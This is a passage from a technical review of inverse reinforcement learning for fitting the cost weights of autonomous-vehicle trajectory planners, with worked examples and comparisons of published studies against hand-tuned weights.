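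The recordings also need cleaning. Huang and colleagues smoothed the NGSIM tracks over two-second windows because the noise in the positions becomes much larger in acceleration and jerk. Morales and Ferreri found that the clock in one pair's recordings ran at three times real time.

### Replacing the human trajectory with one the planner could drive

Even after smoothing, a human trajectory has small irregularities that a planner would never produce. Huang and colleagues built their candidates from polynomial curves, whose jerk hardly ever matched that of the human trajectories. If the human trajectory has more jerk than every alternative, the weights that best explain the driver's choice will reward jerk. To prevent this, Huang and colleagues replaced each human trajectory with a polynomial curve that had the same starting state and end conditions.

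Other teams look through the planner's own candidates for the one nearest to the human trajectory and use that as the demonstration. This step is called projection. Rosbach and colleagues measure the distance between the human trajectory ζ and a candidate π as

d(ζ, π) = ∫ αₜ ‖ζₜ − πₜ‖ dt

At each time t, the formula multiplies the difference between the two cars' states by a discount factor αₜ, then adds up the results over the planning horizon. The difference can include the cars' separation along and across the road and the squared difference in their headings.

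Discounting later distances can change which candidate counts as nearest to the human trajectory. Suppose candidate A is 0, 0.5 and 2 metres from the human trajectory after one, two and three seconds, while candidate B is always 0.6 metres away. Without a discount, A's total is 2.5 and B's is 1.8, so B is nearer. With discount factors of 1, 0.5 and 0.25, A's total is 0.75 and B's is 1.05, so A is nearer. It makes sense to give the early part more weight because the car drives only the beginning of each plan.

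Phan-Minh and colleagues tested whether projection helps by training their scoring model, a neural network, once on the nearest candidates and once on the raw human trajectories. In simulation, the version trained on the nearest candidates stayed closer to the human's path and had a comfort score of 0.84, compared with 0.55 for the other. Their explanation is that the raw trajectories differ in kind from the candidates, and that the planner has no such trajectory to choose when driving.

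Projecting a human trajectory onto the nearest candidate loses some detail. Motional's planner usually generated 50 to 150 candidates, and over six seconds the nearest one was on average about 0.3 metres from the human trajectory, including a penalty for heading differences. But the human trajectories scored 0.96 for comfort, while their nearest candidates scored only 0.88. Some of what made the human driving comfortable was therefore lost before fitting began, and only a better candidate generator could restore it.

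Rosbach and colleagues reject a demonstration when even the nearest candidate is too far from it, reasoning that the human drove outside the limits set for the automated car. A large distance can also mean that the generator lacks the manoeuvre. For example, a driver might cross the lane marking to pass a parked van, while every candidate stays in the lane. The nearest candidate could then be one that slows down behind the van, and without a distance limit the fit would learn from a choice the driver never made. The limit removes the scene from the data, so engineers should look through the rejected scenes for manoeuvres the planner should be able to perform.

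The Volkswagen planner compares about 4,000 candidates per cycle. It discards low-value states while generating them, so the starting weights affect which candidates it produces. Expert-tuned starting weights gave an average projection distance 7% lower than random ones. Rosbach and colleagues suggest regenerating the candidates as the weights improve. They also point out that several candidates close to the human trajectory can serve as demonstrations, which gives more data from the same drive.

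### Generating the alternatives

The simplest source of alternatives is the trajectory generator that the planner uses on the road. Baidu used the same sampling strategy for training and driving, and the Volkswagen, Motional and indoor-vehicle teams also compared the human's choice with their planners' own candidates. The weights are then fitted on the same kind of trajectories that the planner will later use them to rank.

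Alternatives must also start from the same initial state as the demonstration, as they do in Huang and colleagues' study and in *HAD-Gen* (2025), which describes a method for simulating varied human drivers. Huang and colleagues combine final speeds from 5 metres per second below the current speed to 5 above it, in steps of 1, with staying in the lane or moving one lane to either side, which gives at most 33 trajectories per scene. They acknowledge that these may not cover every manoeuvre, and suggest choosing a new target every second instead of one for the whole five seconds.

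*Efficient Sampling-Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving* (2020) uses stricter criteria. The alternatives must share the human's starting state and destination, and their paths must avoid collisions. Wu, Sun and colleagues reason that drivers only consider safe trajectories. This restriction keeps the comparison relevant, but if no alternative collides, the fit can't produce a weight on collisions, and the planner needs a fixed rule for them. Huang and colleagues included trajectories with collisions and set the collision weight by hand to a large penalty, which worked better than learning it.

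A similar argument applies to neural planners. According to Abouelazm and colleagues, earlier systems that learned a cost for every point on a map spent much of their training on places the car could not reach, and this could make training less stable.

The number of alternatives of each kind also affects the learned weights. Maximum-entropy IRL adds up probabilities over all the alternatives, so near-duplicates count repeatedly. Suppose a generator produces 90 slow trajectories and 10 fast ones for a scene where people drive slowly half the time and fast the other half. If every trajectory had the same cost, the method would predict slow driving 90% of the time. To match the recordings, it has to make the cost of each fast trajectory lower than that of each slow one by ln 9, or about 2.2. The drivers then seem to be in a hurry only because the generator produced so many slow trajectories.

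Wu and colleagues correct for this by dividing the space of feature values into bins and resampling until each bin contains roughly the same number of trajectories. On drives through a roundabout without interaction, the correction reduced the average distance between predicted and human trajectories from 0.26 to 0.21 metres. When the driver merged in front of or behind another car, the distance rose from 0.067 to 0.072 metres, but the method gave the human trajectories a higher probability in both cases.

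### Comparing only within the same scene

A good trajectory in one scene can look bad beside trajectories from another. Suppose the human drives at 10 metres per second on a city street and the alternative at 8, while on a motorway the human drives at 30 and the alternative at 28. The human chose the faster option in both scenes. But if the engineer pools the four trajectories and looks for a rule that separates human driving from the alternatives, speed hardly helps, because the motorway alternative is much faster than the human in the city. The fit may then rely on some other feature that happens to separate the two groups.

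Combining trajectories from different scenes can distort the learned weights, a problem Fan and colleagues call background shifting. They illustrate it with two artificial scenes, each containing 100 random trajectories and one human trajectory described by two features. The second scene is a copy of the first, with the same offset added to every trajectory's features. The same ratio of weights best separates the human trajectory from the random ones in both scenes, but combining the scenes gives a different ratio, which is wrong for both. The solution is to compare the human trajectory's cost only with the costs of alternatives from the same starting state. Subtracting one cost from the other cancels whatever the trajectories in a scene have in common.

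They also compared this scene-by-scene training with a network trained to tell human trajectories from random ones across all scenes. Both networks avoided every collision in more than 3,400 simulated cases, but the one trained scene by scene kept forward jerk within limits 98% of the time, against 71% for the other. The two networks also used different loss functions (the measures of error that training reduces), so pooling the scenes may not explain the whole difference. Maximum-entropy IRL with sampled trajectories automatically compares trajectories within each scene, if the engineer keeps each demonstration with its own alternatives.

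### When the learner assumes the wrong options

All this preparation assumes that the alternatives were open to the driver. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) studied what happens when a learning method is wrong about a person's choice set, which is the set of options the person chose from. In their example, a shopper buys expensive peanuts in a flashy packet because they never noticed the cheaper ones. A robot that assumes the shopper considered both will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging.

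If the person does something that isn't on the learner's list of options, it is easy to detect that the list is wrong. In driving, a large projection distance signals this error. Freedman and colleagues therefore focused on cases where the person's choice is on the list but other options are wrongly included or missing. They simulated a robot learning from demonstrations in four small grid worlds containing a goal and patches of lava, with 24 trials for each kind of error. The table gives the average regret, which is how much reward the robot lost compared with one that knew the person's real options. Negative regret means the error helped.

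| Was the best option open to the person? | Options the learner assumed | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Only some of the person's | 0.04 |
| Yes | All of the person's, plus others | −0.04 |
| Yes | Some of the person's, plus others | −0.001 |
| No | All of the person's, plus others | 0.228 |
| No | Some of the person's, plus others | 2.059 |

When the person could choose the best option, the errors did little harm on average. For the first two rows, the researchers prove that the effects cancel if each error is as likely as its mirror image and the person would make the same choice either way. A single error can still do harm. The last row is far worse than the others because the person's choice can be the worst option on the learner's list, and the learner then infers the opposite of the truth. That row's average regret comes largely from a few extreme trials, including one with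 a regret of 24.7. The median regret was zero for every kind of error.

For example, suppose a driver is behind a lorry with cars on both sides. The driver can keep following, with one second of delay, or drop back, with two seconds of delay. The driver chooses to follow. The planner's generator does not account for the cars alongside, so it adds a third option, overtaking, with no delay. If delay is the only feature, maximum-entropy IRL finds the delay weight that maximizes the probability of following. A negative weight would mean that the driver enjoys delay.

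| Alternatives to following in the data | Probability of following if the delay weight is −1 | If it is 0 | If it is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping back | 27% | 50% | 73% |
| Dropping back and overtaking | 24% | 33% | 24% |
| Overtaking | 73% | 50% | 27% |

When the alternatives are the driver's real options, the best-fitting weight on delay is positive, correctly showing that the driver dislikes delay. Adding the impossible overtaking manoeuvre moves the best fit to zero, as if the driver didn't care. If the generator also omits dropping back, the best fit becomes negative, as if the driver liked being held up. A planner with that weight would drive too slowly on an open road. More demonstrations from the same traffic jam would make the estimate look more certain without correcting it.

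Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a large choice set, because this makes the worst kind of error less likely. In the example, adding the option of dropping back improves the answer from "likes delay" to "doesn't care", but that is still wrong. For driving, it is sensible to generate a wide range of manoeuvres and then remove those that the traffic blocked. The evidence for Freedman and colleagues' general advice is limited, since they mostly drew the choice sets at random in toy worlds, and real drivers' options don't vary at random.

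Other drivers react, so deciding which alternatives the traffic blocked requires some care. If a simulation replays their recorded movements, a lane change into a modest gap may end in a crash, even though the driver behind would really have braked. Huang and colleagues therefore let cars follow their recorded tracks until the gap in front became too small, then made them slow down according to a standard car-following model. With pure replay, the weights fitted the training data better but predicted new driving worse. For weights shared by all drivers, the error in the predicted final position rose from 2.68 to 3.17 metres. The researchers suspect that replay wrongly ruled out options that the drivers had.

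Morales and Ferreri used the partner vehicle's recorded future so that errors in predicting the partner would not affect the weights. This recorded future is right for the trajectory the person drove, but less believable for alternatives that would have made the partner react.

Simulating the traffic cannot show whether the driver noticed an option. A gap in the next lane may be visible in the recording but have been in the driver's blind spot, or it may have closed before the driver looked. An engineer could count only gaps that stayed open for several seconds as options, but this would also discard some quick decisions that drivers made deliberately.

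## Fitting the weights

By comparing each demonstration with its alternatives, the engineer can look for weights that explain the human choices. People are too inconsistent for any weights that express a preference to explain every choice. Suppose 100 drivers come up behind the slower car in the three-gap example, and 20 settle into the close gap, 70 into the middle one and 10 into the far one. Only weights of zero, which express no preference, would explain all of these choices. Maximum-entropy IRL, the most common method for driving, avoids this problem by predicting how often people will choose each candidate.

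### From costs to probabilities

The method assumes that a person chooses candidate i with probability

P(i) = exp(−cᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(−cⱼ)

Here cᵢ is the candidate's cost, which is the weighted sum of its features, w·fᵢ. The denominator sums over all the candidates in the scene, including the one the person chose. If one candidate's cost is one unit higher than another's, its probability is lower by a factor of about 2.7. For example, with a delay weight of 1 and a closeness weight of 2, the three gaps have costs of 4, 3 and 4, so their probabilities are 21%, 58% and 21%.

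The exponential form comes from the principle of maximum entropy, which gave Ziebart and colleagues' method its name. Of the many probability distributions that would reproduce the average features of the human driving, the exponential one has the highest entropy. It spreads the probability as evenly as those averages allow and so adds as few assumptions as possible to the data.

The best weights are those that make the recorded choices most probable. It is easier to work with the logarithm of that probability, the log-likelihood:

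L(w) = Σ [ −w·f_human − ln Σⱼ exp(−w·fⱼ) ]

The outer sum runs over the demonstrations. Lowering the cost of the human's trajectory raises the first term, but if the cost of every candidate falls by the same amount, the second term cancels that increase.

In the three-gap scene there are only two weights, so they can be worked out directly. Drivers chose the middle gap 3.5 times as often as the close one, so the close gap must cost ln 3.5 more. They chose it seven times as often as the far one, so the far gap must cost ln 7 more. Putting in the features gives two equations:

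closeness weight − delay weight = ln 3.5 ≈ 1.253

2 × delay weight − 0.5 × closeness weight = ln 7 ≈ 1.946

The solution is a delay weight of about 1.71 and a closeness weight of about 2.97. Putting these weights back into the probability formula recovers the drivers' choices:

| Gap | Delay | Closeness | Cost | exp(−cost) | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close | 0 | 2 | 5.94 | 0.00263 | 20% |
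| Middle | 1 | 1 | 4.68 | 0.00928 | 70% |
| Far | 3 | 0.5 | 6.62 | 0.00134 | 10% |

A planner with these weights always takes the middle gap, because it picks the lowest-cost candidate. Doubling both weights would not change its choice, but it would raise the predicted share of drivers who take the middle gap to 91%. The ratio between the weights therefore describes what drivers prefer, and the weights' overall size describes how consistently drivers act on that preference. Wu and colleagues write the consistency as a separate number that multiplies the reward, then fix it at 1.

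### The update loop

Real data contain thousands of scenes and perhaps a dozen weights, and there is no direct solution. The computer instead starts from some guess and improves it step by step, using the gradient, which is the rate at which the log-likelihood changes with each weight. Differentiating the formula above gives

gradient = Σ [ Σⱼ P(j) fⱼ − f_human ]

The inner sum is the expected value of each feature over the candidates, given their current probabilities. The gradient is therefore the difference between the feature values the current weights predict and those in the human driving. If the weights predict more delay than people accepted, people must dislike delay more than the current weight implies, so the weight should rise. Rosbach and colleagues use this form. The highway study by Huang and colleagues uses rewards instead of costs, so its gradient has the opposite sign, and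 mixing the two conventions will move every weight in the wrong direction.

In the three-gap scene, the drivers' average delay was 1.00 and their average closeness 1.15. If both weights start at zero, all gaps are equally likely and the expected values are 1.33 and 1.17. The first step adds the differences to the weights, giving a delay weight of 0.33 and a closeness weight of 0.02. The model now predicts too many drivers in the close gap, so the next step lowers the delay weight slightly and raises the closeness weight to 0.25. After roughly a hundred such steps, both weights are within about 1% of the solution, though their ratio settles much sooner.

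When the cost is a weighted sum, the log-likelihood has no lower peaks where this search could get stuck. At the top the gradient is zero, so on average the expected features equal those people showed. The highway study by Huang and colleagues shows how this works with real recordings:

1. For each demonstration, generate candidates from the same starting state and simulate how the surrounding traffic responds.
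2. Compute every candidate's features, scale them to lie between 0 and 1, and store them.
3. Start with small random weights.
4. Compute each candidate's probability under the current weights, and from these the expected features.
5. Adjust each weight in proportion to the difference between expected and human features.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5, in this case 200 times.

Fitting one driver's weights to 35 demonstrations took about 18 minutes on a desktop processor, most of it spent generating and simulating the candidates. The updates are quick because they reuse the stored features. Without a short list of candidates, the program would have to add up probabilities over every trajectory the car could drive, which is impossible for continuous movement. Keeping the same candidates throughout also avoids the need to solve a planning problem again during training, which Abouelazm and colleagues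 describe as a common drawback of maximum-entropy methods.

Fitting takes longer for city driving, because predicting how other road users will react is harder. *Conditional Predictive Behavior Planning with Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Human-like Autonomous Driving* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) used a neural network to predict the reactions to each of about 10 to 30 candidates per scene. One update on 64 scenes took 28 seconds on a graphics card, with 9 seconds for the predictions and 19 for the features. At that rate, the paper's 500 updates would take almost four hours. They would process each of the 10,564 training scenes about three times, so storing the features after the first pass would save about two-thirds of the work. A few hours matter little, though, because the weights are fitted before the car drives.

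### Penalties, signs and corrections by hand

If all 100 drivers had chosen the middle gap, the fit would have no finite solution, because larger weights would always make that choice more probable. A similar problem can occur with real data when there are few demonstrations. Engineers therefore subtract a penalty from the log-likelihood, usually λ times the sum of the squared weights. The penalty adds −2λw to the gradient, which pulls every weight towards zero.

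In the three-gap scene, a λ of 0.01, applied to the average log-likelihood per driver, reduces the weights from 1.71 and 2.97 to 1.22 and 2.04. The predicted shares become 26%, 59% and 14%. The planner still takes the middle gap, but the predicted choices are less consistent than the drivers' actual choices. In scenes where the data only weakly constrain a weight, the penalty can largely determine its value.

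A published value of λ is hard to interpret without its formula. Morales and Ferreri use a λ of 0.001 with the average log-likelihood. The highway study's formula uses 0.01 with the sum over all demonstrations. With 35 demonstrations, that makes the penalty 1/35 as strong as the same λ would be with the average. Huang and colleagues chose among 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 by how probable each value made the demonstrations of ten drivers. Such a comparison should use driving data left out of the fit, because the smallest penalty will always fit the training data best.

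The penalty also depends on units. If an engineer measures delay in minutes instead of seconds, the same preference needs a weight 60 times larger, so its squared penalty is 3,600 times larger. Scaling the features first, as in step 2 above, reduces this problem. Wu and colleagues penalise the absolute size of the weights instead of their squares, which tends to set the weights of unhelpful features to exactly zero.

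Morales and Ferreri also forbid negative weights, so that the planner can't be rewarded for jerking or drifting out of its lane. This is sensible in the final planner, but it can hide mistakes in the data. In the earlier example of a driver stuck behind a lorry, a negative weight on delay was a sign that the list of alternatives was wrong. If negative weights had been forbidden, the delay weight would have been zero, which looks much less suspicious. It is worth running the fit once without the restriction and investigating any negative weights.

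Weights that fit well may still need correcting. Morales and Ferreri's fit ranks candidates at single moments, so it can't detect problems that build up over a whole run, such as the two vehicles swapping sides or spinning on the spot. They therefore changed several of the fitted weights by hand, though fitting still reduced the amount of hand tuning.

### Maximum-margin fitting

Maximum-margin fitting, which Ratliff and colleagues used for mobile robots, doesn't predict how often people will make each choice. Its condition for each alternative j is:

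w·f_human ≤ w·fⱼ − mⱼ + s

Here mⱼ is the margin for that alternative, and the nonnegative slack s is the shortfall the method allows. The fit minimises the total slack plus a penalty on large weights.

For each scene, the program only needs to find the alternative with the lowest cost minus margin, which *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) calls the loss-augmented cost. If that alternative breaks the condition, the program changes the weights by a multiple of the difference between the alternative's features and the human's. Because only one alternative per scene affects the update, near-duplicates among the candidates can't distort the weights as they can in maximum-entropy IRL.

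Suppose the required margin in the three-gap scene is 1 for any gap other than the one the driver chose. If every driver takes the middle gap, the smallest weights that meet this margin are 1 for delay and 2 for closeness, which give costs of 4, 3 and 4. If only 70 of the 100 drivers take the middle gap, the weights are the same, provided the penalty is small. The method counts the other 30 as shortfalls but does not account for how common they are. This loses information about the drivers, but a planner that always takes the lowest-cost candidate may not need it.

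Rosbach and colleagues chose maximum entropy partly because maximum-margin methods have trouble with imperfect demonstrations. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) recommends maximum margin when one reward function is clearly better than the alternatives, and maximum entropy when it is better to consider a distribution of reward functions. However, the method derived above gives a single set of weights, and its distribution is over trajectories.

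The choice may not matter much in practice. Huang and colleagues used both methods to fit the same features to the same city driving data, and maximum entropy came only marginally closer to the human drivers. But they had excluded aggressive and unsafe driving from the data, and the methods might differ more on a less consistent group of drivers.

Maximum-margin fitting also works for planners that do more than pick a trajectory from a list. In *Jointly Learnable Behavior and Trajectory Planning for Self-Driving Vehicles*, Sadat, Ren and colleagues (2019) describe an Uber planner that picks the lowest-cost of many coarse trajectories, then refines it by continuous optimisation with the same weights. They combine a maximum-margin loss with an imitation loss, which penalises the distance between the planned trajectory and the human's. Combining them makes sense because weights that choose the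 right coarse trajectory could still refine it badly.

### Ranking the human above random trajectories

Fan and colleagues use a simpler comparison for Baidu's Apollo planner. They assume that, in any given scene, the human's trajectory will usually rank near the top of a set of random ones. For each random trajectory, they take the difference y between the human's cost and the random trajectory's cost, and add up a loss:

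L(y) = y if y ≥ 0, and 0.05y if y < 0

They call the network's output a value, but it is effectively a cost, because minimising this loss makes sense only if a lower output is better. If the human's trajectory has a cost of 5 and the random one a cost of 3, the loss is 2. If the human's has a cost of 3 and the random one a cost of 5, the loss is −0.1. Training therefore concentrates on pairs where the human's trajectory has the higher cost, and gains little from widening the gap where it already has the lower one.

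A Siamese network computes the costs. It consists of two copies of a small neural network with shared parameters, one for the human's trajectory and one for the random trajectory. Each copy takes 21 features at each of 18 points in time, passes them through a hidden layer of 15 nodes, and adds up the results using a learned weight for each point in time. After training, the planner needs only one copy. Because each comparison takes little computation and doesn't need an optimal trajectory, Fan and colleagues could use about 2.8 billion random trajectories.

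This loss works only when the human driving has little inconsistency. A cost of zero for every trajectory gives a loss of zero. Other costs give a lower loss only if the differences where the human's trajectory has the higher cost add up to less than a twentieth of the differences where it has the lower cost. No costs meet this condition when the drivers split 20, 70 and 10 between the three gaps, so the best weights are zero. The method therefore needs random trajectories that are mostly much worse than the human's. But if the human's trajectory nearly always has the lower cost, doubling every cost doubles the amount by which the loss falls below zero, so training needs a penalty, a limit on the network or an early stop to keep the costs from growing indefinitely.

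### Replacing the candidates with a local approximation

Some methods avoid generating a set of candidates. One of these treats the human's trajectory as close to the best in its neighbourhood and approximates the cost around it with a simple curve. If only one number could vary, such as the final speed, and the cost had slope g and curvature h at the human's choice, the log-likelihood would be

L = −g² / (2h) + ½ ln h + constant

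This favours weights that put the human's choice near a sharp minimum of the cost, where the slope g is small and the curvature h is large. For a whole trajectory, the slope is a long list of numbers and the curvature is a large matrix, and the program must invert that matrix.

The approximation suits planners that refine one trajectory continuously, but it can't compare separate local minima of the cost. For example, a driver about to merge can go in front of another car or behind it, and the trajectories halfway between would cause a crash. If the driver went behind, the approximation describes only slightly different ways of going behind. In the highway study, Huang and colleagues also doubt that human driving is always locally optimal.

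Another shortcut compares the human's features with those of only the best trajectory under the current weights. This works badly when drivers disagree. In the three-gap scene, the best trajectory is in either the close gap or the middle one, and neither matches the drivers' average closeness of 1.15, so the weights would keep moving back and forth around the point where the planner switches between the two.

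Wu and colleagues used recordings from roundabouts to compare both shortcuts with their own method of sampling candidates and with a neural method called guided cost learning. They fitted the weights to 80 trajectories of cars driving freely and 150 pairs of cars interacting at a merge, then tested the weights on other trajectories.

| Method | What it does about the alternatives | Fitting time in minutes, free driving and merging | Average distance from the human in metres, free driving and merging |
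|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled candidates | Generates them once | 6 and 5 | 0.21 and 0.066 |
| Local approximation | Fits a curve around the human's trajectory | 60 and 90 | 0.23 and 0.14 |
| Single best trajectory | Finds a new one after every update | 1,800 and 1,260 | 0.29 and 0.14 |
| Neural cost | Generates new candidates after every update | 40 and 30 | 3.73 and 1.53 |

The local approximation was nearly as accurate as sampling in free driving but had twice the error at merges, as one would expect if it matters whether the car goes in front or behind. It was also sensitive to noise and to the choice of features. The comparison comes from the developers of the fastest method, but the difference in fitting time is large enough to be convincing. Sampling would be slower in a planner like Volkswagen's, where the candidates depend on the weights.

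### A neural network in place of the weighted sum

A weighted sum adds each feature's contribution separately, so a metre less distance to another car adds the same cost at any speed unless a feature combines distance with speed. A neural network can learn how features interact, and it can also represent a weighted sum, so with enough data it should fit human choices at least as well. The fitting method can stay the same. The network's output replaces w·f in the probability formula, and the program adjusts the network's parameters to raise the likelihood.

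The published comparisons show less benefit than this suggests. In the city study, Huang and colleagues trained a neural network to score the same candidate trajectories that their weighted sum scored. The table shows how closely each method's three most probable candidates matched the human's trajectory, and how often each method correctly predicted whether the driver would speed up or slow down and which lane they would choose.

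| Measure | Weighted sum | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between final positions, for the closest of three | 2.78 m | 2.91 m |
| Closest candidate was among the three | 69.9% | 68.6% |
| Correct about speed | 95.4% | 96.6% |
| Correct about lane | 90.1% | 89.9% |

The two perform about equally well. With Wu and colleagues' much smaller dataset, though, the neural method did far worse. On a road layout not used in training, its average error in free driving rose from 3.73 to 46.70 metres, while the error of their weighted sum rose from 0.21 to 0.74 metres. But the neural method had to learn its own features from raw trajectories, so the test is better evidence about hand-designed features than about networks in general. Fan and colleagues gave their network ready-made features and hundreds of millions of recorded frames, which is more promising.

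The weighted sum is also much easier to inspect than a network of several layers. An engineer can see that a weight has the wrong sign, or that a driver's weight on jerk is unusually low. With the network, the log-likelihood can have many peaks, so two training runs may end with different cost functions.

Engineers can often get some of a network's flexibility by improving the features. Sadat and colleagues multiply the cost of passing too close to an obstacle by the car's speed, which penalizes near misses more at high speed. The total cost is still a weighted sum whose weights an engineer can read. Morales and Ferreri make the preferred speed depend on the path's curvature.

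Such features still have to describe the behaviour correctly. Morales and Ferreri's drivers alternated between riding close together on a diagonal, about 0.65 metres apart sideways, and riding abreast, about 1.41 metres apart. The cost function had only one preferred separation, and the planner kept the vehicles about 1.16 metres apart. No choice of weights would have reproduced the alternation. The researchers concluded that reproducing it would require a second formation and a rule for switching between the two.

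### One set of weights, or several

An engineer also has to decide how many sets of weights to fit. One set for all drivers uses all the data but averages over people with different preferences. Fitting a separate set for each driver avoids this but leaves much less data for each fit.

The highway study by Huang and colleagues compares personal and shared weights most directly. They chose 100 vehicles, half of which changed lanes, from the US Highway 101 recordings. The features covered speed, forward and sideways acceleration, jerk, closeness to the vehicles in front and behind, collisions, and the braking that the driver caused in others. They fitted personal weights to 35 five-second segments from each vehicle and shared weights to 150 segments from 20 vehicles. They then tested both on 15 other segments from each of the 100 vehicles, measuring the distance from the human's final position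 to the nearest endpoint among the three most probable candidates.

The average error was 2.07 metres with personal weights and 2.68 metres with shared ones, a statistically significant difference. Standard formulas for car-following and lane-changing had an average error of 4.50 metres, and assuming constant speed gave 4.99 metres. These two methods each produced only one trajectory, so the best-of-three measure gives the fitted weights an advantage.

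The advantage of personal weights is probably smaller than it looks. The overlap between the fitting and test pieces helps the personal weights most, and weights fitted to such a short drive may reflect a slow lane or an approaching exit as much as the driver's style. A better test would be to fit a driver's weights on one day and test them on another.

Personal weights also depended more on accurate predictions of traffic. When the researchers replaced the recorded movements of other cars with forecasts, as a real planner would have to, the error rose from 2.07 to 2.32 metres for personal weights and from 2.68 to 2.72 metres for shared ones. This reduced the advantage of personal weights from about 0.6 to 0.4 metres. Shared weights relied more on the feature that measures how much the car forces others to brake. With the recorded traffic, removing this feature raised the error to 3.41 metres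 for shared weights and 2.20 metres for personal ones.

Other evidence suggests that shared weights can work well for new people. Morales and Ferreri tested their fitted weights on a pair of drivers they had left out of the fit. The weights gave the drivers' actual choices a typical probability of 3.5%, almost the same as for the pairs used in the fit. Choosing at random would give 0.8%, and equal weights on all the scaled features gave 2.3%, so much of the improvement over chance came from the features and their scaling, before any fitting.

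If a car's owner supplies only a few hours of driving, a compromise is to start from the shared weights and penalise distance from them rather than from zero. The owner's weights then differ from the shared ones only where the driving data clearly support a change. For junctions without traffic lights, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Fictitious Play-Based Potential Differential Games for Learning Human-Like Interaction*, instead train a network to predict each driver's weights from the map, the driver's goal and the recent movements of all the cars. The network can predict weights for a new driver without a separate fit, but an engineer then has to check the network as well as the weights.

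Weights can also vary by type of road. Rosbach and colleagues fitted separate sets for straight and curvy roads, arguing that a weighted sum can't easily capture both. They compared these with random and hand-tuned weights but not with one learned set for both kinds of road, so the benefit of separate sets remains unmeasured. Using several sets may also make the car change its behaviour abruptly when it switches from one set to another.

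Comparing weights between driving situations also requires care. In Wu and colleagues' study, the weight on jerk was 0.363 times the weight on forward acceleration in free driving but only 0.007 times at merges. They interpret this to mean that drivers pay less attention to jerk when they interact with others. But they scaled each feature by its largest value in the data, so part of the change comes from the scaling if those values differed between the free-driving and merging recordings.

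## What learned weights have achieved against other ways of tuning

A company with a hand-tuned planner will want to know whether learned weights would improve its driving, or at least save work. A fair test would change only the weights and keep the planner, features and candidates the same. It would also spend similar effort on both sets of weights, and judge the driving by a measure that was not used to tune either set. None of the best-known studies, which date from 2016 to 2022, does all of this. Their baselines range from an expert's settings to a simple formula, so results that sound alike can support quite different conclusions.

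### Against weights set by hand

The city study by Huang and colleagues comes closest to changing only the weights. It kept the candidates, the features and the predictions of other road users the same, and took the weights from maximum-entropy IRL, maximum-margin fitting or an expert's manual tuning. In 2,246 city scenes, both sets of learned weights matched the recorded drivers' ranking of the candidates more closely than the manual weights did. Huang and colleagues call the improvement significant but report no statistical test.

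This result supports learned weights over hand tuning less strongly than it seems to. The fitting program adjusted the weights to match the recordings, and the test measured how well they matched other recordings. The expert tuned from experience, and Huang and colleagues don't say how long the expert spent or whether the expert was trying to match the recordings. The test was also open-loop, so the planner proposed trajectories at recorded moments but never drove them. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this and add that they did not examine safety-critical situations.

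The weights may also partly imitate another planner instead of human drivers. The researchers chose the tracks of the self-driving cars that collected Waymo's data as demonstrations because these cars didn't drive aggressively or unsafely. The researchers treat these tracks as human driving, but the cars' software may have been in control for some of them.

Rosbach and colleagues also started from an expert's weights, in a planner for a Volkswagen prototype. Its cost function had 12 features. Seven described the car's motion, such as acceleration and jerk, and the others included distance from the lane centre and the kerb. They recorded drives in static surroundings and switched off the recognition of other road users, so the results don't cover driving in traffic. They learned separate weights for straight and curvy roads and tested them on other stretches of road.

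| Starting weights | Fall in distance from the human trajectory, straight road | Fall on curvy road |
|---|---|---|
| Expert's | 22% | 4% |
| Random | 73% | 43% |

The falls in the second row are large mainly because random weights are so bad. They do show that the method can work without an expert's starting point, which would help a team with a new planner. The first row is more informative about hand tuning, and there the gain on curvy roads is small. The comparison also favours the learned weights, because the expert supplied a single set for general driving while IRL produced one for each kind of road. An expert who tuned a separate set for straight roads might have gained part of the 22%. However, the distance also varied less from one planning cycle to the next after learning, and passengers may notice that more than a small change in the average.

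After every planning cycle, the researchers reset the car to the position the human had driven to, which can hide a serious fault. Suppose every plan first moves the car five centimetres towards the kerb and later brings it back. Each plan stays close to the human trajectory, so the planner scores well. On the road, however, a new plan would replace each one before it brought the car back, so the car would keep moving towards the kerb.

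In the earlier study *Watch This*, Wulfmeier, Wang and Posner (2016) compared learned costs with a stronger baseline, the hand-made cost function their own vehicles already used. They trained neural networks to turn laser scans into cost maps for a converted golf cart, which drove on footpaths and cycle lanes in Milton Keynes, England. Thirteen people drove the cart for more than 120 kilometres over a year, producing over 25,000 short trajectories. The best network's predicted paths were about 30% closer to the human paths than those from the hand-made costs.

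Wulfmeier and colleagues also tested how many human-driven paths each map would wrongly reject. They set a cost limit strict enough to reject every path in a set of artificial collisions. At that limit, the hand-made map rejected 44% of the driven paths and the best network rejected 21%, but one of the other two networks rejected all of them. With one laser scanner tilted by one degree, the hand-made map rejected 97% of the driven paths. The best network, which could learn from data with the same fault, rejected 53%.

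That is good evidence against this cost map, especially since its designers had good reason to make it work. But the network built its own features from the scans, so the study can't show whether better weights on the hand-made features would have done as well. Some of the trajectories also overlapped, and the researchers split them at random between training and testing, so the network had probably seen parts of the test routes. Like the Volkswagen study, this one left out moving traffic.

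None of these studies measures how much work automated tuning saves, though saving work may be the main reason to automate it. *Fast Parameter Tuning for Rule-base Planners towards Human-like Driving* does report that a program tuned a rule-based planner in 95.25% less time than tuning by hand, or about 21 times as fast. The program tries out parameters and scores the resulting plans with a measure learned from human driving by a method similar to IRL. However, it ran on parallel computers, and the time an engineer spends on features, data and checking doesn't shrink by the same factor.

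### Against another learned cost: Baidu's Apollo

Baidu's study is the largest, with more than 1,000 hours of driving, but it doesn't compare learned weights with hand-tuned ones. Fan and colleagues trained the cost function for the part of Apollo that chooses the car's speed along an already fixed path. They tested it in more than 3,400 simulated cases of about two minutes each, with stops, turns, lane changes, yielding and overtaking. They compared it only with the network they had trained on all scenes at once.

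| Share within the limit | Trained scene by scene | Trained on all scenes at once |
|---|---|---|
| No collision | 100% | 100% |
| Speed | 100% | 99.49% |
| Forward acceleration | 99.33% | 86.80% |
| Sideways acceleration | 99.97% | 99.97% |
| Forward jerk | 97.77% | 71.20% |
| Sideways jerk | 82.77% | 82.57% |

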